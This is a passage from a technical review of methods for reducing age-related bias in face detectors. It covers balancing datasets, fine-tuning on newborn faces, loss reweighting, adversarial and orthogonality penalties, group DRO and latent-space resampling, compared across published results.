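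The recommendation to drop 20% may also be partly due to chance. Dropping 10% of the repeated Black faces left the error for Black people 12.8% above its original level, and dropping 20% left it 22.1% above. Some larger cuts raised it by only about 5%. With 29 copies of each face, dropping a fifth of them at random leaves practically every person in the training set, so these increases can't come from a loss of variety. They probably reflect random variation between training runs. If results vary this much, the fairest of more than 30 mixtures would probably look less fair if it were trained again.

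Balancing has had better results in software that spots AI-generated faces. In *FairForensics* (2026), models trained on data balanced by sex, age and race together were generally fairer than models trained on unbalanced data, even when the test data were unbalanced. *Age-Diverse Deepfake Dataset* reports that three models became fairer across age groups after training on a set with a wider range of ages, which fits the idea that the variety of training examples matters as well as their number.

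### When equal numbers are the wrong target

Adding faces from a group makes most sense when the detector misses that group because it has seen too few different examples of it. In WIDER FACE, people aged 18 and under made up a small share of the training faces but had the highest recall. Raising their share to match the adults' could widen the age gap by improving recall for the group that already has the highest. If the added faces replaced those of older adults, the group that most needs help would also lose training data.

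Training on equal numbers from each group may not bring a lagging group level with the others. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports that a recogniser trained on equal numbers of men and women matched 99.24% of white men's mug shots and 97.45% of white women's. With 75% women in the training data, the gap shrank from 1.79 points to 1.02, but mostly because men lost 0.65 points; women gained only 0.12. Much of the difference came from the test photographs. When the researchers chose pictures in which men and women showed similar areas of face, the recogniser failed to match women about as often as men, or less often, in both sets of mug shots, with no new training data. If a detector misses older people because their faces are smaller or darker in the photographs, training on equal numbers of each age won't fix that either.

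A gap can also shrink because the detector gets worse for the group it had detected best. When Moussi and colleagues left women out of their face detector's training data, the gap in recall between the sexes fell from 1.5 points to 0.7, but only because the detector became worse at finding women, who had been ahead. That training set produced the smallest gap, so a developer choosing by gap size alone would have picked it.

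The age mix of a balanced training set also depends on where the developer draws the age bands. With the three bands in the example, people aged 60 or over get a third of the training faces. With ten-year bands from 0 to 99, they get 40%, and people in their nineties get as many as people in their twenties. Balancing several traits at once is harder still. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* tried to equalise 189 combinations of age, race and gender. If the rarest combination has 20 faces, cutting every combination to 20 leaves only 3,780 faces.

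A smaller increase may bring most of the benefit. In the example dataset, matching the number of adult faces would take 7,500 new older faces, while reaching the 12% share suggested by Rolf and colleagues' formula would take about 800. The formula may not hold for face detection, so a developer would do better to try several shares, such as 5%, 10%, 15% and 25%, and stop once recall for older people levels off or another group's starts to fall.

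## Adding faces from a missing age group: the case of infants

Newborns are nearly absent from general face datasets. WIDER FACE includes at least one infant, whose picture Bin-Obaid and colleagues use in a diagram, but such pictures are probably rare. Hausmann, Salekin and colleagues (2022) slightly overstate this when they write, in *Robust Neonatal Face Detection in Real-world Clinical Settings*, that the dataset contains only adults and older children. Hospitals want cameras that can monitor newborns, so several teams have collected newborn faces, fine-tuned a detector on them and measured the improvement.

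### InfantFace before and after

For InfantFace, the newest of these detectors, Bin-Obaid and colleagues started with YOLOv11m, a medium-sized general object detector. They trained it on 2.2 million pictures from VGGFace2, a face recognition dataset, and then fine-tuned it on newborns. (They also used CelebA, FDDB and WIDER FACE, but only for testing and for separate fine-tuned versions.)

The newborn images came from 228 hospital videos, each 45 seconds long, of 113 infants. Half of the videos show a heel prick for a blood test and half show something painless. The team took nine frames from each video, and one member drew all the boxes by hand. Frames from 56 infants went into the training set and frames from the other 57 into the test set, so no infant appeared in both.

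| Detector, tested on newborns | AP50 | AP50:95 |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| SCRFD, an efficient single-pass detector | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| DSFD | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| InfantFace before fine-tuning on newborns | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| InfantFace after fine-tuning on newborns | 0.96 | 0.67 |

Fine-tuning raised AP50 by 0.09 and AP50:95, which depends more on how closely the boxes fit, by 0.27. Much of the benefit therefore came from closer-fitting boxes. Because the same person drew the boxes for training and testing, the detector could also have learned that person's way of drawing them.

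The three general detectors scored 0.98 to 1.00 on ordinary photographs from WIDER FACE and much lower on newborns, but the selection of photographs exaggerates this gap. Bin-Obaid and colleagues kept only the WIDER FACE photographs in which all three detectors found a face and roughly agreed on its position, which almost guaranteed near-perfect scores.

*NeoLoc-68*, a later paper by the same team (Bin-Obaid, Cobo and colleagues, 2026), reports how often a model missed newborns' faces, which average precision doesn't directly show. The team trained the model to find the face and its landmarks together. On 566 frames of newborns, it missed the face in 5.3% (about 30 frames) before fine-tuning and 1.77% (about 10) afterwards. The team had left out frames in which something covered the whole face. The model's starting weights came from a neonatal face detector, so the 5.3% figure may already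 include some benefit from newborn images.

### How much data the gains took

The earlier work starts with *NICUface* (Souley Dosso, Kyrollos and colleagues, 2022), named after the neonatal intensive care unit. It fine-tuned RetinaFace and YOLO5Face on newborns. *Modèle basé sur le Transformer pour une détection robuste du visage* (Bouras, 2024), a thesis on children in intensive care, gives the two fine-tuned models' scores on the hardest pictures. *Neonatal Face and Facial Landmark Detection from Video Recordings* (Grooby, Sitaula and colleagues, 2023) used images from three public collections. The largest dataset, with 5,000 images of 1,000 newborns, comes from *Towards a Deeper insight into Face Detection in Neonatal wards* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues), presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2024.

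| Study | Newborns | Images | Before | After | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souley Dosso and colleagues, RetinaFace | 317 | 2,714 | 52.1% | 79.7% | AP50, hardest pictures |
| Souley Dosso and colleagues, YOLO5Face | 317 | 2,714 | 48.9% | 88.0% | AP50, hardest pictures |
| Hausmann and colleagues | 36 | 8,826 | 61.7% | 99% | Accuracy in cross-validation |
| Grooby and colleagues | 258 | 366 | 64.6% | 84.7% | AP50:95 |
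| Zhao and colleagues | 600 | 3,000 | – | 89.5% | AP50 |
| Bin-Obaid and colleagues | 56 | 1,026 | 87% | 96% | AP50 |

The counts are for training data, except for NICUface, where they cover the whole dataset. A few dozen infants and about a thousand frames were enough for a clear gain in the InfantFace test. But the rows don't show how much each extra infant adds, because the test pictures, detectors and measures all differ. Measuring that would require training one detector on increasing numbers of infants.

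The number of images is also a poor measure of their variety. Hausmann and colleagues had about 245 frames per infant, all from videos lasting one to six minutes, while Grooby and colleagues had one or two images of most infants.

Fine-tuning also gives the new faces far more weight than ordinary training would. If Bin-Obaid and colleagues had mixed their 1,026 newborn frames into the 2.2 million VGGFace2 pictures, about one training picture in 2,150 would have shown a newborn, whereas every picture used in fine-tuning showed one. The gain therefore reflects both the new examples and the increase in newborns' share of the training pictures from almost nothing to 100%. Adding the same frames to the original dataset might have achieved much less.

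More data didn't solve the problem completely either. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the RetinaFace version of NICUface on their 600 training infants, and its recall barely reached 95% even at the most lenient threshold. They then raised AP50 from 89.5% to 93.5% with the same images by changing the detector's design. One change lets the detector use the area around a hidden face, such as the body, and the other keeps the boxes it predicts will fit best. When they passed the detected faces to software that assesses pain, the improved detector raised the number of one-minute videos assessed correctly from 39 to 44 out of 50 (78% to 88%).

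### A weak baseline and a change of ward

Hausmann and colleagues emphasise more dramatic figures than those in the table. On a separate test set, their detector's accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 7.37% for an "off the shelf" model. But the off-the-shelf model was a general object detector trained to find people, not faces. It often drew a box around the whole baby, and sometimes around a carer's hands too, which counted as a miss.

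The comparison in the table, 61.7% against 99%, is fairer because the baseline was trained on WIDER FACE, a dataset of faces. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the newborn images, because the baseline was an older version of YOLO.

The drop from 99% to 68.7% is more informative. Both figures come from babies that the detector had not trained on. The first group was having short procedures such as a heel prick, like the training infants, and the second was recovering from surgery. All of them were newborns in the same hospital, so age can't explain the 30-point difference. Accuracy fell similarly in a 2024 follow-up, from 99% to 62.7% on 14 additional infants, according to Bin-Obaid and colleagues.

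Results also varied so much between infants that the average over the eight in the surgical test is a poor guide to how well a detector would work on another infant. Each infant had 512 frames. The fine-tuned detector found the face in all 512 for one infant but in only 22 for another, while the general object detector found that second infant's face in 142.

### Age, pose and hospital equipment

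Newborns in hospital differ from the people in WIDER FACE in pose as well as age, and tubes, tape and masks cover parts of their faces. Ben Salah, Jouvet and Noumeir (2025), in *PICU Face and Thoracoabdominal Detection Using Self-Supervised Divided Space–Time Mamba*, attribute detectors' failures in intensive care to both undeveloped facial features and medical equipment. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Infant Pain Detection* adds lighting and pose to these causes. Fine-tuning on hospital newborns adapts a detector to all of these differences at once, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the gain comes from age.

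Grooby and colleagues come closest to isolating one of these factors, the orientation of the face. They ran each detector on the same picture rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and kept the box with the highest confidence. Rotation helps when a baby is lying sideways, but it doesn't change the baby's age, the equipment or the lighting.

The published average precision covers only the pictures in which a detector returned a box, so missed faces don't lower it. Dlib, an old detector, scored 100% on AP50 although it returned no box for 97.8% of the pictures. Recall on the 89 test pictures is the share of pictures with a box multiplied by the share of boxes that were correct.

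| Detector | Fine-tuned on newborns | Recall, original picture | Recall, best of four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | No | 19% | – |
| RetinaFace | No | 76% | 98% |
| YOLOv7Face | No | 100% | 99% |
| NICUface | Yes | 55% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 from Hausmann and colleagues | Yes | 80% | 88% |
| The same YOLOv5, retrained by Grooby and colleagues | Yes | 92% | 97% |
| YOLOv7Face, retrained by Grooby and colleagues | Yes | 100% | 100% |

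Rotating the image raised RetinaFace's recall from 76% to 98% without any new training images. Most of its misses in this test therefore came from the way the babies were lying, not from their age. Rotation makes detection slower because the detector has to run four times.

YOLOv7Face found every face before it had trained on any newborns. Retraining raised its AP50:95 from 64.6% to 84.7%, entirely because it placed the boxes more accurately. That helps software that measures a pulse from skin colour, but it doesn't mean that fewer babies go undetected.

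NICUface, however, missed almost half of the faces in the original pictures, even though its developers had trained it on two of the three collections used in the test. In this test, fine-tuning on newborns was neither necessary nor sufficient for good recall. The pictures were fairly easy, though. Most came from a Chinese maternity department, and Zhao and colleagues complain that the images in both collections NICUface was trained on are cropped. Age might matter more in harder pictures, such as those of a premature baby under a breathing mask.

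General face detectors also perform poorly on hospital patients older than newborns. Bouras studied pictures of 282 intensive care patients, from infants to older children, and attributes the poor results to hidden faces, changing light and extreme poses. DETR, a detector with a different design, did better than RetinaFace after training on WIDER FACE alone. With thermal images to help locate the patient, it reached an average precision of 71.6%, 15.3% better than RetinaFace, before any fine-tuning on hospital pictures.

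One InfantFace result also suggests that some of the gain doesn't require training on newborns. When Bin-Obaid and colleagues fine-tuned their detector on 3,780 WIDER FACE photographs instead of hospital frames, its AP50 on newborns rose from 0.87 to 0.90, a third of the full improvement. They think these photographs resemble the hospital frames in appearance or setting more than the other public datasets do. Hospital frames of newborns were still needed to reach 0.96, but it is unclear whether the detector learned from the babies' faces or from the cots and tubes around them. To find out, researchers could fine-tune one copy of the detector on healthy newborns at home and another on adults in hospital beds, then test both on newborns in hospital.

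### What fine-tuning does to other faces

Fine-tuning can make a detector forget what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. When a detector trains only on newborns, the loss doesn't include errors on adult faces, so a parameter change that improves detection of newborns lowers the loss no matter how much it harms detection of adults.

Developers can limit the damage by changing fewer parameters, adjusting them in smaller steps, or mixing some of the original faces into the new training set. Bin-Obaid and colleagues did the first two. They froze the part of the network that extracts general features and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, to a tenth of its earlier value.

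They also tested the detector on ordinary photographs before and after, which Hausmann, Grooby, Zhao and their colleagues did not do.

| Test set | AP50 before | AP50 after | AP50:95 before | AP50:95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| VGGFace2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| FDDB | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| WIDER FACE | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

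At an IoU of 0.5, the detector got worse on only one of the four general datasets, CelebA, and it improved on WIDER FACE. Its boxes on CelebA already fit the faces loosely, so a small change in their shape could have pushed many below the 0.5 threshold without the detector missing many more faces. The stricter measure fell on all four datasets, which suggests that the detector now draws boxes more like those on the hospital frames.

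Forgetting was worse in the other direction. The detector's AP50 on newborns dropped from 0.87 to 0.65 after fine-tuning on CelebA, and by the same amount after fine-tuning on FDDB, a set of news photographs. Differences in how annotators drew boxes probably also explain part of this drop. A developer who fine-tunes a detector for its most common users should still check its accuracy on rare ones.

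These tests do not separate results by age on any of the four general datasets, so a gain on children, for example, could hide a loss of accuracy on older people. The scores show that InfantFace still works on ordinary photographs, but not whether fine-tuning on newborns created a new gap between other age groups.

### Retraining for older adults with dementia

Researchers have done much less work of this kind on older adults. The review *Strategies to Mitigate Age-Related Bias in Machine Learning* found only eight studies that tried to reduce bias against older adults, six of which used images of faces.

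The closest counterpart to the newborn studies concerns facial landmarks, not face detection. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* describes how Taati and colleagues (2019) tested existing software on older people with dementia and on older people living independently. Measured against positions marked by human experts, the software's landmarks were significantly more accurate for the people living independently. Retraining the software on faces from both groups improved its performance.

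This supports the idea that examples from a missing group can help, but it doesn't show that a detector would miss fewer older people, because a landmark model starts from a face that other software has already found. Both groups were old, and the difference between them came from dementia or something that accompanies it, such as how people hold their heads or move their faces. A developer could add thousands of photos of healthy 80-year-olds to a training set and still have no examples of people with dementia, for whom the software worked worst.

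## Reweighting the loss and changing what the model learns

A developer who can't collect more photographs of older people can give the existing ones more weight in training. Reweighting leaves the training set unchanged and multiplies each face's loss by a number that is larger for rarer groups. Yang and colleagues tested this on both versions of RetinaFace, along with four methods that change which features the detector learns. Their 2022 results are still the best evidence broken down by age. Moussi and colleagues trained face detectors on photographs from the same dataset four years later but did not test reweighting.

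### Weights based on group size

Yang and colleagues give each face the weight

w = share of the smallest group / share of the face's own group

and multiply both parts of its loss, the face/background part and the box part, by w. Faces from the smallest group get a weight of 1, and all others get less. The table applies the formula to 10,000 invented training faces, grouped by age alone.

| Age group | Faces | Weight of each face | Total weight |
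|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 18–39 | 6,000 | 0.083 | 500 |
| 40–59 | 2,500 | 0.2 | 500 |
| 60 and over | 500 | 1 | 500 |

Every group now has the same total weight, so people aged 60 or over account for 25% of the total instead of 5%. An error on one of them adds 12 times as much to the loss as the same error on someone aged 18–39. Over a full pass through the data, reweighting has roughly the same effect as repeating each older face 12 times, but adds no training time.

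Yang and colleagues define the groups by age, gender and skin tone together, so the weight of an older woman with dark skin depends on how rare that combination is, not on how rare older people are. Four age groups, two genders and six skin tones would give 48 combinations, some with very few faces. If a combination had no faces, the smallest share would be zero and so would every weight, so the developer has to leave empty combinations out. If most of the empty combinations involve older people, older people get less total weight than other age groups.

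*Bridging the gap in FER* uses the same formula for expression recognition, with groups defined by age and expression. The researchers kept the weights when they tested two further methods because the combinations worked better.

### Noise, label errors and background

Weighting makes training noisier, because the loss depends heavily on a small number of faces. A standard way to measure this is the effective sample size:

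effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

In the example, the weights add up to 2,000 and their squares add up to about 892, so the effective sample size is about 4,500. If losses vary equally within each group, the weighted average over all 10,000 faces is as uncertain as a plain average over 4,500. Weighting by more traits reduces the effective sample size further. If 20% of the people in every age group had dark skin and the developer weighted by both traits, it would be about 2,900.

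The noise is worse in small batches. In a random batch of 30 faces, people aged 60 or over should have a quarter of the total weight, but some batches contain none of them, and almost one in five contains three or more, which gives them at least 40% of the weight. The influence of older faces therefore swings widely from one update to the next. Larger batches or smaller steps reduce the swings but can slow training.

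Reweighting also magnifies labelling errors. If 1% of the people aged 18–39 are mislabelled as over 60, those 60 errors make up 11% of the oldest group, and each counts about 12 times as much as it should. This is a serious risk with WIDER FACE, because a classifier supplied most of the age labels that Amazon released for the training photographs.

Background causes a different problem, because it has no age and the formula therefore gives it no weight. If the developer leaves background at a weight of 1, faces lose influence, because their average weight in the example is only 0.2. The network will then give faces lower scores. Suppose that patches with a certain appearance are faces with probability q, and that those faces have weight w. The score that minimises the loss is

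wq / (wq + 1 − q).

For patches that are faces 60% of the time, the score that minimizes the reweighted loss is 0.6 if they resemble people over 60 and 0.11 if they resemble people aged 18–39. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss all the younger faces among these patches. Multiplying every weight by 5 brings the average weight back to 1 and raises the two scores to 0.88 and 0.38.

Weighting therefore works partly like a lower confidence threshold for older faces, and it also makes the detector mistake more background that resembles them for faces. In face recognition, developers can adjust scores after training, which *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes as simple and effective. A face detector has no age label for a box when it scores the box, but weighting can build a similar shift into the detector during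 training.

### What weighting did to the age gap

Weighting the loss barely changed RetinaFace's results by age overall. It widened the spread in recall between age groups from 1.54 to 1.69 points in the light version and narrowed it from 1.51 to 1.46 points in the heavy version. Recall averaged across age groups fell by 0.01 points in both.

It helped more with skin tone, where the spread fell from 1.31 to 0.98 points on the light detector and from 0.96 to 0.85 on the heavy one. Yang and colleagues also report an overall bias figure, which matches the average of the spreads for age, gender and skin tone. That figure improved by 4.1% on the light detector even though the age spread got worse, so the overall result alone would mislead a reader about age.

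One likely reason for the poor result is that the weights depend on a group's size, not on how often the detector misses faces in that group. The formula gives extra weight to people aged 18 and under, for whom recall was already highest, which could widen the gap. For skin tone, the extra weight went to the groups with lower recall.

Another reason, according to Yang and colleagues, is that weighting works poorly when a group has too few examples. The changes in the age spread are also small enough to be due to chance, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

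### Four methods that change the features

A detector like RetinaFace has two main parts. A feature extractor turns each region of the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a smaller detection head turns the features into a score and a box. The other four methods that Yang and colleagues tested all add a classifier that predicts a person's age group, gender or skin tone from the same features, but they use the classifier in different ways.

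Two of the methods are adversarial, which means they train the feature extractor to make it hard for a classifier to predict age from the features. The idea is that if the features contain no information about age, the detection head can't treat ages differently.

The first adversarial method uses a uniform confusion loss. For each face, it takes the probability c that the classifier gives to each of the K groups and adds the penalty

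−(log c₁ + log c₂ + … + log c_K) / K.

The penalty is smallest when the classifier gives every age group the same probability. With four groups, it is 1.39 if all four probabilities are 0.25, but 2.29 if one is 0.85 and the others are 0.05. To lower the penalty, the feature extractor has to remove whatever reveals the person's age. The developer also has to train the classifier to predict age groups correctly, because otherwise it could give equal probabilities whatever the features are. The formula Yang and colleagues print doesn't include that training step.

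The second adversarial method, gradient reversal, alternates between two steps for each batch:

1. Train the classifier to guess the group as accurately as possible.
2. Train the feature extractor and detection head to lower the detection loss while raising the classifier's loss.

A constant, α, controls how much detection performance the second step gives up to mislead the classifier. Both adversarial methods can hurt detection by removing features, such as glasses, that are associated with age but also help to find faces.

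Yang and colleagues designed the other two methods to avoid this. Their orthogonality penalty lets the features contain information about age, but discourages the detection head from using them in the same way as the classifier. It measures the overlap between the parameters of the two:

penalty = |detector parameters · classifier parameters| / (length of the first × length of the second)

Suppose there are only two features, and the detection head multiplies them by 3 and 4. If the classifier multiplies them by 4 and 3, the penalty is 24/25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. If it multiplies them by 4 and −3, the penalty is 0. The head and the classifier still use both features, but a change that makes a face look older to the classifier no longer has to change the detection score. Training is also simpler than with the adversarial methods, because no part of the network is trained against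 another.

The attention method does the opposite and uses age. The classifier predicts the person's age group, and the network converts this prediction into a multiplier for each feature, which it applies before the features reach the detection head. The detector could then rely more on the eyes for one age group and more on the outline of the head for another. This resembles training a separate detector for each group, but without sharp boundaries, so someone who looks about 60 gets a mixture of the multipliers for both neighbouring groups.

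### Results for all five methods

The table gives group-average recall and the spread between age groups, both averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Method | Light: recall | Light: age spread | Heavy: recall | Heavy: age spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.19% | 1.54 | 70.87% | 1.51 |
| Weighting | 65.18% | 1.69 | 70.86% | 1.46 |
| Gradient reversal | 65.46% | 1.48 | 69.73% | 1.56 |
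| Uniform confusion | 65.21% | 1.55 | 71.26% | 1.23 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 65.35% | 1.50 | 70.77% | 1.24 |
| Attention | 64.88% | 1.69 | 70.74% | 1.30 |

Uniform confusion on the heavy detector gave the best result for age. It reduced the spread from 1.51 to 1.23 points and raised recall by 0.39 points. With four age groups, this means the gap between the best and worst groups went from somewhere between 3.0 and 4.3 points to somewhere between 2.5 and 3.5. This is a real improvement if it holds up, but most of the gap remains.

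Gradient reversal did worst on the heavy detector, where it lowered recall by 1.14 points and slightly widened the age spread. It still had the best overall bias figure of any method, mainly because the gender spread fell from 1.08 to 0.76 points.

None of the methods significantly improved results for age on the light detector. For the heavy detector, Yang and colleagues report only that each method significantly improved results for at least one of the three traits, which may not include age. Their test also compares recall only for the lowest group, so it doesn't show whether the change in the spread is significant.

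The results depend heavily on the detector. Uniform confusion gave the best age result on the heavy detector but had no effect on the light one. Attention helped on the heavy detector but made results worse on the light one. Only the orthogonality penalty narrowed the age spread on both, and it did so by just 0.04 points on the light detector.

The comparison may also favour the four newer methods. Yang and colleagues trained several versions of each, with α set to 0.1, 1 or 10, and chose among them using the same results they report. They generally required recall to stay within half a point of the original detector's. Weighting has no such setting, so it had only one chance to do well by luck. A fair test would choose α on one set of labelled faces and measure the age gap on another.

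### Why the effect of weights can fade

A weight matters only while the network makes errors. If the network gives a face a probability of 0.999, the loss is about 0.001, and a weight of 12 raises it only to 0.012. An unweighted face with a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. A large network that trains for long enough can classify every training example correctly and with high confidence, and the weights then have almost no effect on the loss.

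Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 17 weightings, from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of pictures labelled as dogs no longer clearly depended on them. Networks with different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

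Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, use margins to explain mathematically why the effect of weighting fades over long training. In simple networks that can separate the two classes perfectly, long training moves the boundary towards the position that leaves the widest margin on both sides. That position depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on their weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small repeat of the experiments, also found that the effect fades.

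Developers can preserve the effect by stopping training early. In one of Byrd and Lipton's tests, a language model's predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers usually fine-tune that model for three or four. Some forms of regularisation can also help. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters and so stops the network from becoming ever more confident, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

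Weights are awkward to use because their actual strength depends on settings unrelated to age. A developer who chooses a weight of 12 could get the effect of a much smaller one if they train for longer.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why reweighting helps early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With the reweighted loss, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, a network learns the differences between common classes about √R times as fast as those between rare ones, where R is the ratio of their sizes. Reweighting removes most of this delay but doesn't change the final network.

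Their theory uses the square root of the usual weights, which other researchers have also found works well in practice. In the example with four age groups, square roots would give people over 60 about 12% of the total weight instead of 25%, and the effective sample size would be about 8,200 instead of 4,500. This milder weighting seems a sensible starting point for a face detector, although none of these studies tested it on one.

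### Whether weights fade in a face detector

Byrd and Lipton studied ordinary classifiers, and the effect of loss weights will probably fade less in a face detector. WIDER FACE includes many tiny and blurred faces that are hard to fit, and the box loss rarely reaches zero because a predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly. Byrd and Lipton also found that weights still had an effect after 1,000 passes through the training data in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, and the heavy version of RetinaFace also uses a residual network.

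Weights may matter less in the larger detector, based on Yang and colleagues' results. Weighting changed the age spread by 0.15 points on the light version and 0.05 on the heavy one, and the skin-tone spread by 0.33 and 0.11. But the changes for gender were tiny and went the other way, so this is weak evidence.

Making a weighted network larger can also increase its errors on rare groups. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained weighted networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. Few of the blond people were men, so a network could do well on most pictures by using gender as a shortcut. The smallest network got 25.6% of its worst group wrong. The largest ones fitted every training image but got more than 60% of that group wrong, because they had memorised the few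 blond men and relied on the shortcut for everyone else.

Discarding data worked better than reweighting it. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the images, a large network misclassified 15.1% of the worst group. Removing most of the blond women and the men with other hair colours makes the shortcut less useful, whereas reweighting keeps all of those images in the training set.

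This may not carry over to age in face detection, because faces of all ages have the same label. Gender can mislead a hair-color classifier about blond men, but no obvious feature would lead a detector to accept most faces and reject most older ones as background. In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, increasing model size no longer hurt accuracy on the worst group once the misleading feature was removed. The heavy RetinaFace also had about the same age spread as the light one.

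Weights have a more predictable effect when a developer retrains only a network's last layer. That layer has far fewer parameters, so it often can't fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights work in this case but need to be larger than the ratio of the group sizes. For a rare class with share π, the weight that equalises the two classes' errors in their model is

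(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ),

where δ is the number of features divided by the number of training examples. If π is 5% and there are 1,000 features and 20,000 examples, the usual weight is 19 but the formula gives 37. If there are only 10,000 examples, no weight is large enough to equalise the errors. In this setting weighting also gave lower errors than discarding data, the reverse of what Sagawa and colleagues found for large networks.

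The formula is for two classes with different labels, so a developer couldn't use it directly for age groups. But the situation it applies to is common. For example, Mittal and colleagues also changed only one layer when they fine-tuned MTCNN, and they had just 1,486 faces. They tried training on balanced subsets but didn't try weighting the faces, which would have let them keep every one.

### Giving weight to the group with the highest loss

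Weights based on size give children extra influence even if the detector already finds them most easily. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, avoids this by minimising the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an efficient way to do it:

1. Start with the same weight for every group.
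2. Measure the loss on some training examples, and multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network using the new weights, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the losses for four age groups, from youngest to oldest, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. If η is 1, much larger than a developer would choose, the weights go from 25% each to 19%, 21%, 24% and 35%. The oldest group gains weight because the detector does badly on it, regardless of the group's size. As its loss falls, its weight grows more slowly, and another group's weight can start to grow faster.

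Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training and with balanced training, which draws equally often from each group. The table shows each method's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Task | Ordinary training | Balanced by size | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds and water birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

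On the sentence task, balancing by size slightly lowered accuracy on the worst group, because the network concentrated on a rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can correct for this during training. However, these figures depend on strong regularisation or early stopping. On the hair task, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group when the network was trained with standard settings until it fitted its training data. With a much stronger L2 penalty, group DRO scored 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%.

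A low training loss for a small group can also be misleading, because the network may have memorised that group's examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss before comparing the losses, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. On the bird task, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5%. When C was too high, the model did better on the small groups but worse on the large ones.

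*STaR-DRO* (2026), which isn't about faces, recommends waiting until at least the second pass through the training data to use this kind of weighting. Early in training, a group may have a high loss only because the network has not yet learned useful features. The paper also treats weight decay, a form of regularisation similar to an L2 penalty, as part of the method rather than a minor setting.

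None of these studies applied group DRO to a face detector, and doing so is risky if older people have a high loss because many of their faces are tiny or hidden. More training can't reduce that loss much, but group DRO would keep adding weight to those faces, and the detector could get worse for everyone else. A developer could limit this risk by comparing age groups only on faces of similar size and visibility.

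### Rare faces without age labels

All the methods so far need age labels, which most training photographs lack. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (2019), Amini, Soleimany and colleagues proposed a resampling method that doesn't need them. The network itself identifies which faces look unusual, and the method draws those faces more often during training.

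They use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. To rebuild faces well, those numbers have to describe the main ways in which faces differ. The same network also learns to judge whether the image shows a face. At the start of each pass, the algorithm counts how common each value of each number is among the training faces. It then draws each face with a probability proportional to the product, over all the numbers, of

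1 / (share of faces with a similar value + α).

The smaller α is, the more strongly the method favours rare faces. Suppose one of the numbers describes head angle, and 20% of faces look straight ahead while 1% look sharply to the side. With α at 0.01, the algorithm draws each sideways face about 10 times as often as each frontal one. With α at 0.1, the ratio is less than three. Faces that are rare in several ways get much larger increases because the factors multiply.

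The training set had 200,000 face crops from CelebA and 200,000 pictures without people. The faces sampled most often had hats, glasses, shadows, tilted heads or darker skin. Amini and colleagues tested the network on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from Africa and Europe, divided by gender and skin tone. With the strongest setting, average accuracy rose from 95.13% to 97.36%, and the variance between the four groups fell from 28.84 to 9.43, which reduced the standard deviation from 5.4 to 3.1 points. Accuracy rose for men with dark skin and stayed about the same for men with light skin, so the gap narrowed without harming the better served group.

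The task was much easier than ordinary face detection. As Mittal and colleagues point out, Amini and colleagues treated detection as deciding whether an image contains a face, and each test picture contained just one. The network judged crops of different sizes without having to place a box around the face, and a picture counted as correct if the network recognised a face in any crop. Since every test picture contained a face, a network that always answered "face" would have scored 100%, so this test can't be used to tell whether the improvement came with more false alarms.

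They also didn't test it by age. They report that the numbers their network learned captured age among other traits, which suggests that the method could draw older faces more often. But it favours anything unusual, so it may draw a young adult in an elaborate hat more often than a 75-year-old facing the camera. Amini and colleagues also found that accuracy remained lower for men with dark skin than for men with light skin, which they attribute to the small number of examples. Their method can find older faces without age labels, but it can't add more to a training set that has few.

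## What narrowing the gap costs in overall accuracy

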